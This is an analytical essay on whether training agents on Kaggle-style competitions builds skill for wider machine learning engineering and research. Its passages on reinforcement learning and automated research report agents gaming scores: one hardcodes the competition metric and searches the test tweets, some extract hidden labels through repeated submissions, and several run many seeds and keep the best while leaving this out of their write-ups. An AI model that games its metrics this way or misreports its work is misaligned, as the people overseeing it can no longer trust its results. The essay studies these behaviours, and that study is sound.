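Debugging starts without a settled problem, since much of the work is finding out what is wrong. For example, SmolLM3's training kept slowing down. According to the *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), the team traced the slowdowns to the program that fed text to the model, which built an index that grew as training went on. Training speed was a useful metric here, and the team could tell that a replacement program had fixed the fault because the slowdowns stopped.

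Another fault was harder to notice. After a trillion tokens of training, the model was doing worse than the team expected. The cause was an error in tensor parallelism, a technique that splits the calculations inside a model across several processors. Each processor should have had its own random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random choices, but they all had the same one. The team had to start the run again, discarding training equal to about 9% of the 11 trillion tokens it would eventually use.

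The team had scores for this model before anyone found the error, but only someone with an idea of what the scores should have been by then could have seen that something was wrong. On Kaggle, competitors can get that idea from the leaderboard.

Monitoring a training run is little like a competition. Nobody has listed the possible faults in advance, and the run continues whether or not anyone acts. A useful warning has to come before the final results can confirm it, but stopping a healthy run is expensive. Even so, OpenAI's agents succeed at most of the checks on training runs, and far more often than at complex coding for inference. Agents can evidently do well at work that doesn't resemble a competition, so the five questions are a poor guide to what they can do.

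### An invented 40-hour week

The invented hours below show how the definition applies to one week of work. An engineer is building a filter that selects web pages for the text used to train a language model.

| Work | Hours | Problem, data and metric all supplied? | Serves a measurable score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing the problem: what the filter should keep, and for which model | 3 | No | No |
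| Cleaning the sample pages used to build the filter | 10 | No | Yes |
| Building the evaluation that will score the filter | 6 | No | No |
| Making a simple baseline filter | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Sweeps over the filter's settings | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ablations of its rules | 5 | No | Yes |
| Debugging | 5 | No | Yes |
| Reporting the results | 2 | No | No |
| **Hours that count** | **40** | **9 (22.5%)** | **29 (72.5%)** |

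If the problem, data and metric must all be given to the engineer, only the baseline and the sweeps qualify, and they take 9 hours. Even the metric for those came from the engineer, who spent six hours on it earlier in the week. If any work that serves a measurable score counts, 29 hours qualify. Two people could therefore agree about what the engineer did in every hour and still disagree about whether most of the week resembles Kaggle.

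Work that serves a score takes up more than half the week only if data cleaning is included. Everything else that serves a score totals 19 hours, just under half. If all the cleaning counts, including either ablations or debugging as well brings the total above half.

Neither definition is ideal for an argument about training, because the narrow one leaves out work that competitors also do and the broad one includes work that they get little chance to practise. It might be better to count the kinds of work that someone entering a competition would do. Entrants debug their own code, and they can run ablations to decide what to keep in a model. Adding those tasks to the baseline and the sweeps gives 19 hours, or 47.5% of the week. Two hours of simple data repairs, which a competition might also require, would bring the total to 21 hours, or "most" of the week.

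### Evans and Brownlee

A 2014 exchange between Julia Evans and Jason Brownlee was about a similar question of definition. Evans worked on machine learning at the payments company Stripe. She had tried a Kaggle problem with a standard algorithm, got nowhere near the leaderboard, and worried that she was bad at the subject. She explained the mismatch between her job and her Kaggle result by saying that building a model was only one of seven steps in her work, and that Kaggle had already done almost all the others.

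Brownlee, replying on Machine Learning Mastery, said he totally agreed about the wider process. But he thought that what people do in a competition is machine learning, and that the wider process should have another name, such as data science. So there is a lot of agreement despite the opposing titles. If "machine learning engineering" means only building models, step 2 is close to true by definition, but the term then doesn't cover most of what Evans did at work.

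Brownlee also defended narrow tests. An employer may give a job candidate a self-contained problem because learning enough to work on the company's real code could take days or weeks. The employer then needs some confidence that the skill carries over to the job, which Brownlee called the hard part.

More tentatively, Brownlee suggested that a data analyst or business analyst could do much of the other work, while building a great model is very hard. If so, competitions at least exercise the scarcest skill. But Brownlee was judging what people could do in 2014, and agents now build models that earn Kaggle medals, so model building may no longer be the scarcest skill.

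He was closer to Evans on the value of winning entries. He wrote that the finely tuned models that win competitions are fragile and hard to reproduce, understand or put into production, and that most businesses want a "good enough" model.

### What Netflix did with its winning entries

Evans and Brownlee both pointed to the Netflix Prize, a competition that began in 2006, before Kaggle existed. Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. The format was nearly the same as Kaggle's. As *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* describes, a public leaderboard showed each team's error on one set of ratings, while only Netflix knew the errors on the set that would decide the prize.

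The metric was the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̂ᵢ)² ]

Here n is the number of ratings, rᵢ is the number of stars a customer gave and r̂ᵢ is the predicted number. If every prediction is wrong by exactly one star, the RMSE is 1. Netflix wanted better recommendations, and Xavier Amatriain, who worked there, called this error a "proxy question" that was easier to measure. *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013) is his first-hand account of what the company did with the results.

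A year into the competition, Netflix awarded a progress prize for an improvement of 8.43%. The winning team reported more than 2,000 hours of work and had combined 107 algorithms. Netflix took the two that performed best, which had errors of 0.8914 and 0.8990 alone and 0.88 in a simple blend. It put both into use after more engineering to make them handle over 5 billion ratings, instead of the 100 million they were built for, and adapt as customers added new ratings.

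*Box office boffo for brainiacs* (Copeland, 2009) reported on the ceremony at which the final winner, a team of seven called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, received the million dollars. Their entry was an ensemble, which combined the predictions of hundreds of models. Netflix tested some of the new methods but decided that the extra accuracy didn't seem to justify the engineering effort. Its focus had also moved beyond predicting ratings.

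The last gains were also hard to get because people rate films inconsistently, which limits how accurate any prediction can be. Amatriain notes that this limit was fairly close to the 10% target. A tiny gain can decide who wins a competition, but a company has to compare that gain with the cost of building and maintaining hundreds of models.

Evans was therefore right that Netflix didn't use the winning model, but the company still benefited from the competition. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) wrote in *The Netflix Recommender System* that Netflix still used algorithms from the competition to predict ratings six years after it ended. By then the company had moved from mostly posting DVDs to streaming, and it could see what people watched and when they stopped. Predicted stars were no longer the main basis for recommendations. Netflix had found better goals than the competition's metric, and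 judged changes by running trials to see whether customers kept watching and stayed subscribed.

### Decisions made before the agent starts

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *MLE-Smith*, a system that turns raw datasets into competition tasks without human help. They published the instructions for its three agents, which all run on OpenAI's GPT-5, so the host's work is unusually visible.

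The first agent, the Brainstormer, explores a dataset and proposes up to three competitions. For each it chooses what to predict, which data to use, how to process them and which metric would be fair. Its instructions allow only precise and reliable labels (the known answers from which a model learns). The second agent, the Designer, writes the task description, splits the data into training and test sets, and writes the scoring program. It also renames files whose names might reveal the answers, and makes sure that every category in the test data also appears in the training data. A third agent, Refactor, puts everything into a standard format. Programs then check the files, a language model reviews the task for leaked answers and unsuitable metrics, and another agent tries to solve it.

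An agent that later practises on the task therefore never has to decide whether a doubtful label is good enough, or whether the data can answer the question. In the invented week, these decisions are part of the 19 hours of framing, cleaning and building the evaluation. The pipeline also starts from fairly tidy material, since Qiang and colleagues sampled from datasets with high Kaggle usability scores.

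They produced 606 verified tasks from 224 datasets, at an average cost of $0.78 per task. To check the tasks' quality, they tested eight language models on 50 of them and on 50 existing tasks designed by people. They rated the models on each set by how often one beat another, and the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.982, out of a maximum of 1. That is good evidence that the generated tasks can replace human-designed competitions for ranking models, but not that either set resembles a machine learning engineer's job. Eight models is also a small sample, and they ranged from GPT-4o-mini to the far stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

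*MLE-Smith* also complicates the opposing view, because it uses a language model to make choices that people usually associate with problem framing, for less than a dollar. But the model only has to find a question that a given dataset can answer. The CHAMPS hosts, by contrast, started with a question that mattered to chemists, found no suitable database and had to compute the data themselves.

### METR's messiness score

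METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has a finer way to measure how far a task is from a tidy exercise. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, listed 16 features that they expected to make real work harder than their test tasks. A task gets one point for each feature it has, for a "messiness" score between 0 and 16. The features fall roughly into five groups:

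| Group | A task gets a point for each of these that applies |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Scoring isn't fully automatic; the instructions leave out something about scoring that affects what to do; there is no ready way to check an answer midway; a result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and graders check for this |
| Mistakes | A resource can run out for good, such as a limited number of guesses; it is hard to return to the starting point; a fairly weak human would be likely to make an irreversible mistake early on |
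| Surroundings | Things change even if the agent does nothing; it is hard to tell which effects the agent caused; opponents exploit weaknesses; several processes need coordinating in real time |
| Origin and novelty | The task comes from real life and nobody has simplified it; the agent must find information it couldn't already know; an unusual constraint makes the task much harder |
| The agent itself | The agent must modify itself or make its own tools; it must permanently improve its general abilities |

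By a rough count, the CHAMPS competition as it appears in MLE-bench would score 2, one point for its real-life origin and one for providing no score midway. The invented week would score about 6, because it comes from real life, requires the engineer to find things out, and has all four features in the scoring group, assuming that colleagues review the filter. For example, a filter could do well on the evaluation and still be too slow to run on billions of pages.

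Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for messiness in two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, that cover software engineering and machine learning. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. On HCAST, each extra point lowered the success rate by roughly 8.1%, after allowing for how long the task takes people. But agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. On tasks that take people under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both groups between January 2023 and May 2025.

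The score is an imperfect measure of the gap because it weights every feature equally, although a missing metric may matter far more than a limited number of guesses. Kwa and colleagues also chose features they expected to be hard for the models of the time, so the link between messiness and failure partly reflects that choice and may be weaker for later models.

Their own small experiment shows how hard such effects are to predict. They took a task of finding a fact in a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the question less specific about where to look. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", but the document used the name "ARA report", so o1 often searched for the exact words in the question, found nothing, and guessed. Without that hint,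 it searched more widely.

The later post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used the language model GPT-5.4 to grade METR's tasks on about 25 yes-or-no factors, to find out which ones make tasks difficult for AI. Agents do better on MirrorCode, a newer set of programming tasks, than on METR's usual tasks. The post quotes METR's suggestion that this is because the MirrorCode tasks have precise specifications that a program can check, or because AI companies already train their models on similar tasks, or both. Only the first explanation would mean that clear scoring itself makes work easier for agents.

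## Does training on competition-style tasks build skill that carries over?

Agents that practise on competitions usually get better at competitions they haven't seen, although some of the gains are small. There is much less evidence that this practice helps with the rest of a machine learning engineer's job, and experiments with agents in other settings suggest the benefit could be slight.

Training an agent on the CHAMPS competition and a hundred others could improve its performance on CHAMPS itself, on competitions it has never tried, or on work that isn't a competition, such as finding out why a training run has slowed down. These three results are easy to confuse. Step 3 of the argument requires gains on both new competitions and other work, because much of the job doesn't have the form of a competition.

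### How a score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning on a Kaggle-style task, the agent reads the description and writes a program that loads the data, trains a model and predicts the test answers. A grader scores the predictions, and the score becomes the reward.

Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The reward for a valid submission was its score on the test data, with the sign flipped where lower scores are better. A program that failed earned −10, even if its only mistake was not saving its predictions in the correct place. To give partial credit, they had a separate copy of the model insert lines that printed a message after each stage, such as loading the data, and added 0.1 for each message that appeared. They didn't let the agent insert these lines itself, because it might have learned to print "loaded data" without loading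 any.

They also had to stop quick programs from dominating the training. A program that takes one minute can finish ten times as often as one that takes ten minutes, so it has roughly ten times as much influence. In a competition about requests for free pizza, the model settled on logistic regression, a simple method that ran in under a second and scored 0.64, although slower methods did better. Yang and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each program by its running time:

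update ∝ Δt · Â · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the model writes program a for task s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change to the model that would raise this probability fastest. Â is how much better the program scored than expected, and Δt is its running time. The slow program still finishes a tenth as often, but each run now counts ten times as much. With this correction the model found better, slower solutions, though its programs still tended to get faster during training.

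A reward based only on the final score can also reinforce the wrong behavior. In another competition, the task was to pick out the words in a tweet that conveyed its mood. The metric was Jaccard similarity, which is the number of words two phrases share divided by the total number of distinct words across them. Without partial credit, the model learned to write this metric into its program and search the test tweets for the best phrase instead of training a machine learning model.

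### A small model that beat larger ones

Yang and colleagues report that their trained model got the best score on 8 of 12 MLE-bench competitions, compared with much larger models prompted inside AIDE, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a version of GPT-4o that ran for 100 hours. In their published scores, it is first on only 7, and on one of those none of the larger models produced a valid submission. The result is still striking for such a small model.

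But the researchers didn't test the model on competitions it hadn't trained on. They trained it separately for each competition, for one to three days on eight GPUs, and then graded it on the same one. They leave generalisation to new tasks for future work. The reward and the final score also came from the same test data, and they reported the best of 128 final programs. A human competitor never gets that much feedback from the hidden answers.

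The experiment was limited to 12 competitions where the untrained model could already produce at least one valid program in 128 attempts, since otherwise it would have had no success to learn from. So the experiment shows that reinforcement learning is an effective, if expensive, way to enter a competition, but not whether the model learned anything it could use in another.

### Practising on artificial competitions

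To find out whether practice helps with new competitions, a developer needs to train one model on many tasks and keep others back. This is slow, because each attempt involves training a machine learning model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, got around this by generating small artificial competitions with a system they call SandMLE. They started from 60 MLE-bench competitions and used language models in four roles:

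1. A "Data Strategist" reduces a real competition to its abstract structure and moves it to another subject, so that classifying photographs of animals might become classifying damage to roads. It also invents a hidden rule for the right answers, for example that the share of edge pixels in a photograph, plus some noise, determines how severe the damage is.
2. An "ML Developer" writes a program that generates 50 to 200 examples following the rule. The program also trains a few simple models, whose scores become the thresholds for medals.
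3. An "MLOps Engineer" writes the grader.
4. A "Technical Writer" writes the description, without giving away the answers.

Programs then discarded any task whose medal thresholds were in an impossible order, such as a silver threshold that was harder to reach than the gold. This left 848 training tasks. Running an agent's code took 14 seconds on average, compared with 196 seconds for the original competitions.

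The reward has a maximum of 1. An agent earns up to 0.1 for laying out its reasoning in the required format and 0.3 for a valid submission. Beating the median threshold adds 0.1, bronze and silver add 0.2 each, and gold adds the last 0.1. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and the training algorithm compares them with one another:

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four attempts earn 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.12. The bronze-medal attempt, which earned 0.7, gets about +1.6, so training makes it more likely. The two valid but poor attempts, which earned 0.4, get about −0.8 each, so training makes them less likely.

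Zhou and colleagues tested their agents on MLE-bench Lite, the benchmark's 22 low-complexity competitions. None of these had served as a starting point, so the test measures performance on new tasks of the same form. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 3 medals to 5, the 14-billion model from 4 to 5, and the 30-billion model from 3 to 6. The paper reports these as relative improvements of up to 100.7%, which is correct but makes one to three extra medals sound like more than they are. It is still encouraging that practice on a hundred or so invented examples at a time helped at all with real data.

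The gains also depended on the program around the model. The 30-billion-parameter model won 3 medals inside AIDE both before and after training, but went from 4 to 6 inside a similar program called AIRA. Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on 62 other Kaggle competitions from a collection called MLE-Dojo. With MLE-Dojo's own program, the 30-billion-parameter model went from beating 29% of human competitors on average to 39%, but the 14-billion-parameter model barely changed inside AIDE.

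Zhou and colleagues got worse results when they trained other copies of the models to imitate Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at the 60 original competitions. On MLE-Dojo, with its own program, this training cut the 30-billion-parameter model's result from 29% to 7%, mostly because the model stopped producing valid submissions. A model can evidently pick up habits so specific to one set-up that they get in the way in another, even when the type of task stays the same.

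### Larger gains on new competitions

*Frontis-MA1* (2026) reports a bigger improvement on new competitions. It trained a 35-billion-parameter model on tasks drawn from a pool of 5,758, after removing any that overlapped with the test sets, as *AceGRPO* did. The model won medals in 60.6% of its attempts on MLE-bench Lite, up from 39.4% before training. A second model trained in the same way improved from 34.9% to 53.0%. The results cover three attempts at each competition, so these gains are much stronger evidence than one or two extra medals.

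Some of this came from imitation, since the model first learned from 26,259 examples, mostly produced by stronger models. It also practised drafting, improving, debugging and combining programs, the same four operations that the search program in the test uses. The model had therefore already practised the test's way of working, though the competitions were new.

The developers also tried the model on NatureBench Lite, ten tasks in which an agent tries to match results from scientific papers. It matched the published result on 7, versus 5 for the untrained model in the same search program. They call this initial evidence of transfer "beyond competition-style MLE" (machine learning engineering), but acknowledge that ten tasks are few. The tasks are also still Kaggle-style, so they differ from the training tasks more in subject matter than in form.

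*MLExpert* helps show where such gains come from. Its base model won medals in 37.9% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite. Training on examples of general agent work raised this to 47.0%, and training on examples of machine learning engineering raised it to 62.1%. Reinforcement learning then brought it to 72.7%. So about a quarter of the total gain came before any training specific to machine learning engineering. Practice alone wasn't enough, because two more standard reinforcement learning methods, starting from the same 62.1%, lowered the rate to 56.1% and 60.6%.

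### What happens when the setting changes

The experiments so far all test agents on tasks with a given metric. Evidence about larger changes in the task has to come from tasks outside machine learning. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five environments: an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a text game about crafting objects, household chores described in text, and a grid world. They trained each model in one environment at a time and tested it in all five.

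Training improved scores much more in the practised environment than in the others. Training the 7-billion-parameter model only on easy shopping tasks raised its score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5. Averaged over the five environments, training raised scores in the practised environment by about 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other four environments, scores rose by an average of 3.3 and 3.4 points, respectively.

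Results varied widely around these averages. Training on search questions raised the 7-billion-parameter model's shopping score by 18.5 points, probably because both environments reward good search queries. But training in the grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues concluded that the model had come to depend on the list. An agent trained on competitions might similarly come to depend on a supplied metric, though their study doesn't test this.

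Xi and colleagues also have some evidence on whether a wider variety of environments fixes the problem, as Erdil and colleagues expect. Models trained in one environment and then another mostly kept the first skill while learning the second. Their results in environments they hadn't practised in were mixed. Agents that trained in the shop and then in one other environment improved by 10 to 16 points on the crafting game, but training in the grid world after the crafting game lowered the shopping score from 38.3 to 23.0. However, training in two environments is a small test of an argument about very large collections of them.

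The 3-point figure doesn't apply directly to machine learning engineering. Xi and colleagues used small models, and their environments differ from one another in basic ways, such as which commands the agent can give. A competition and a debugging job in a lab can both consist of reading files and running Python code, so more of the skill may carry over between them. But all five environments have a definite condition for success, so even the largest change in the study doesn't require an agent to decide what success would be.

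### Competition skill and general coding skill

One can also ask whether doing well in competitions takes a special skill. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) compares four systems built for machine learning tasks with a plain coding agent called Malena. A harness is the program around a model that controls what the model does next. The purpose-built harnesses use methods such as searching through a tree of candidate programs or coordinating several agents. Malena gives the model one long session to read files, write code and run it. The model also has a few tools for registering submissions, checking the time left and managing background jobs.

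In each comparison, all systems used the same model and the same graphics processor, and had 24 hours per competition. On 30 MLE-bench competitions, most of them of medium complexity, Malena with the model GLM 5.2 won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best purpose-built system. With Kimi K3, Malena tied for first at 60.0%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, one purpose-built system won medals in 50.0% of attempts and Malena in 44.4%, but the difference could have been chance. A purpose-built system did clearly better only with Gemma 4 31B, the weakest model, where it beat 43% of human entries on average and Malena beat 32%.

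This is a big change from 2024, when GPT-4o won far more medals inside AIDE than inside general-purpose programs. In a separate comparison, Brilliantov and colleagues found that letting the model run code and inspect the data helped most. Adding search methods or extra agents beyond that brought no significant improvement.

*Frontis-MA1*, by contrast, offers some evidence that purpose-built search helps. With the same model, its standard search program had a higher medal rate than general coding agents in all four comparisons, by 3 to 8 percentage points. But the comparisons used the 22 easier competitions, so one medal changes the rate by 4.5 points, and with GLM 5.2 the general coding agent had the better average ranking against human competitors. Purpose-built search may still help a little, but it is no longer necessary for a good result.

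The highest scores in these papers, published between July and October 2026, show much the same thing:

| Competitions | Model | Program around the model | Medal rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench Lite (22) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, a general coding agent | 72.7% | *Frontis-MA1* |
| MLE-bench Lite (22) | Kimi K3 | Claude Code, a general coding agent | 72.7% | *Frontis-MA1* |
| MLE-bench Lite (22) | MLExpert, after all training stages | Its own harness | 72.7% | *MLExpert* |
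| MLE-bench Lite (22) | Frontis-MA1-35B | Enhanced version of its own search program | 71.2% | *Frontis-MA1* |
| 30-competition subset | GLM 5.2 | Malena | 62.5% | Brilliantov and colleagues |
| 30-competition subset | Kimi K3 | Malena | 60.0% | Brilliantov and colleagues |

The scores of 72.7% on one set of competitions and 60.0% on the other aren't directly comparable, because the sets differ in difficulty and the papers used different hardware and time limits. On MLE-bench Lite, specialised training brought a 35-billion-parameter model almost level with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

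Faults in the benchmark also affect some scores. Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four competitions before comparing Malena with the other systems. Three had given agents files that revealed test answers. In the fourth, CHAMPS, agents never received the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle's competitors had. The benchmark's maintainers knew of the faults but left them in place to keep older results valid. None of the four competitions is in MLE-bench Lite.

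If a plain coding agent can match systems designed for competitions, the reason could be that competition skill is mostly general coding skill. That would support step 3, because general coding skill is useful throughout the job. Another possible reason is that the model inside the general harness was specialized for competitions by training on many Kaggle-style tasks. Nobody outside the companies that developed GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 knows what those models trained on, and Chan and colleagues' contamination checks don't cover them.

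Even if the models had never practised on competitions, the result would show only that general coding skill helps in competitions. Step 3 makes the reverse claim, that practice in competitions builds skill for other work. A good programmer may do well in her first Kaggle competition, but that would not show that competitions are the best way to train programmers.

### Are agents learning standard recipes?

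The strongest objection to step 3 is that agents may learn recipes for one format, such as starting from a pretrained model and blending several models at the end. These recipes would help on almost any new competition, so even testing agents on competitions they had never seen couldn't reveal the problem.

Brilliantov and colleagues labelled the techniques in programs that agents wrote during runs on ten competitions. Malena started with a fairly even mix of work on data, model design and training. Towards the end it concentrated more on blending models and adjusting the final predictions. With two different language models, it also arrived at pseudo-labelling, a popular Kaggle technique in which a model labels new examples and then trains on its own labels.

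Malena was one of the two systems whose techniques appeared least often in other systems' runs, which suggests that it didn't only follow well-known recipes. But this compares agents only with other agents, and a technique that is rare among them could be common among people.

A defender of step 3 can reply that human engineers also rely on standard recipes, such as the proven designs that Hugging Face recommends, and nobody thinks they lack skill because of it. Some habits that competitions reward are also useful almost anywhere. The final submission Malena chose was 1.9 percentile points below the best one it had made, while the gap was 6.8 points for a method that made separate attempts from scratch. Brilliantov and colleagues think this is because Malena kept testing on the same data, which made its scores comparable. An engineer comparing two versions of a text filter also needs to test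 both on the same data.

The reply is convincing about recipes in general, but people usually learn theirs where factors besides accuracy also matter. Such factors led Netflix not to use the blend of models that won its competition. In a competition, a blend like that just gets a better score, so training on competitions can teach an agent how to use a recipe without teaching it when the recipe is a bad idea. A developer could include running costs in the reward, but would first have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a faster or simpler model.

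A fair test would train two copies of a model, one on competitions and the other on an equal amount of ordinary programming, then compare them on the same debugging, data cleaning and ablation tasks. If the copy trained on competitions did better, it would have learned something from them that the other copy didn't learn from ordinary programming. Winning more medals on MLE-bench can't show whether the skill carries over, even if the competitions are unseen, because the benchmark only tests competition tasks.

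## How do agents fare as research becomes less like a competition?

AI agents do best at research when they are given a metric that known methods can improve a lot. They do much worse when a large improvement requires a new method. In a small study where agents were given research questions but no metric, they handled nearly all the engineering, but experts rejected the papers they wrote.

These findings come from studies with different models, budgets and graders, so the cause of the decline is less clear than the decline itself.

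### Making training code run faster

Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The agent rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

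This is very close to a Kaggle-style task. It lacks only hidden data, which it doesn't need because the score is a running time. Anthropic warns that the 52 isn't a speedup of real training, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code left. Code that many engineers have already tuned would leave less. The human figure is what a person could manage in about a day, not the best people could do. Comparing the two Claude models with each other is safer, since both took the same test.

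METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of a similar job, but with people in charge. Participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The 1.8 is a better guide than the 52 to how much sooner a project might finish, because it measures working time saved rather than the speed of the finished code. However, it compares two AI models, not AI with no AI.

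### Training a strong model with a weak teacher

In April 2026, Anthropic published a more ambitious project, on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This is a small-scale version of an AI safety problem, in which people may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a weak "teacher" model with 0.5 billion parameters and a stronger "student" with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred.

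They measured success as the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it trains on the correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered three quarters of the gap, so its PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, and shared results and code through a forum. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. At eight hours a day, the two researchers would have worked about 112 hours, roughly a seventh of the agents' total.

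The agents did more than tune known methods. One of their ideas, which Wen and colleagues found rather alien, was to train only on the half of the examples whose teacher labels best matched how the student already grouped similar examples. That alone recovered 0.75 of the gap. But people had chosen the problem, the data and the scoring, and had given each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that agents without these directions soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers. Anthropic had also picked a problem that was "unusually well-suited to automation" because it has one objective measure of success.

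The scoring was also looser than Kaggle's, where the final ranking depends on private scores. Wen and colleagues let agents submit predictions as often as they liked, and reported the final result on the same data. Some agents took advantage of this by changing one answer at a time to see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label, or by training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest result. On a set of maths problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the teacher. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but they had predicted none of it.

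Results on other data are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on coding, where the human-tuned methods recovered about half as much. The second-best recovered 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at coding. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly, and they tested only one, so this is weak evidence that the agents' methods fail at full scale, but nobody has shown that they work there.

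A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had more success with transfer, largely because of a better metric. The researchers asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, in small language models. The score for each kind was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five public tests, so a large improvement on two tests and none on a third gave a score of zero. The agents never saw the test questions.

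For all ten kinds of behavior, the agents' top method also improved the result on another test they didn't know about. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when agents had only one test to improve, the result did not generalize. The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, but the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best.

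Both projects support the defenders of competition-style training in one respect, by showing that agents given a metric to improve can produce useful research results and not only a higher leaderboard rank. But the results depended heavily on the people who chose the metric, a choice competitors don't get to make. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

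### Can agents match a new human method?

Epoch AI designed a test in which familiar methods were unlikely to be enough (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to match a recent invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), without having seen it. SDPO is a post-training technique in which a model teaches itself using its previous mistakes. Post-training is the stage that shapes a language model's behavior after it has learned from a large body of text.

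GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, and no internet access, to develop a new technique that beat a strong existing method. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training significantly slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods at similar training times, the share fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's share at 2%, effectively no improvement.

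Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best. If ten runs of the same method score between 49 and 51 by chance, reporting only the best one makes a useless method look about a point better than average. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. A Kaggle competition's private test data would expose some of this inflation.

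Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra got the highest score in the test by rebuilding part of SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so agents had trouble making a good idea work as well as finding one.

The test has covered only one invention, and Epoch AI chose a paper whose idea had succeeded. Other researchers may have looked for a better method at the same time and found nothing, but they don't appear in the comparison. An average researcher with 3,000 GPU-hours might also have fallen well short of SDPO.

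### Separating invention from tuning

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *MLS-Bench*, a set of 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. They argue that scores on benchmarks like MLE-bench reflect implementation and tuning as well as the choice of method, so they tried to design tasks where only a better method would improve the score.

In each task, the agent can change only one component, such as the optimizer (the rule that adjusts a model as it trains). The rest of the code is locked, so the agent can't just train for longer. When it can redesign part of a model, it also can't make the model much larger. Without this limit, some agents beat the best human methods just by submitting bigger models. The agent receives working code for at least three strong human methods, and its own method has to run in at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes.

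On each measure, the worst of the human methods scores 0 and the best scores 50. Lyu and colleagues then take the geometric mean across settings, so an excellent result in one can't make up for failure in another. The strongest human method averaged 42.6 rather than 50 over the 12 areas because different methods win on different measures. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 36.0 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.9. The other three models scored between 23.2 and 27.8.

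Despite these averages, Opus 4.6 beat the best human methods in robotics, by 45.6 to 41.7, and in optimisation and theory, by 50.1 to 41.3. It was furthest behind in trustworthy learning, which covers subjects such as privacy and resistance to attacks, where it scored 27.6 against 45.6. The agents had only 20 actions and three test runs per task. The models date from early 2026, so newer ones could well have closed the gap.

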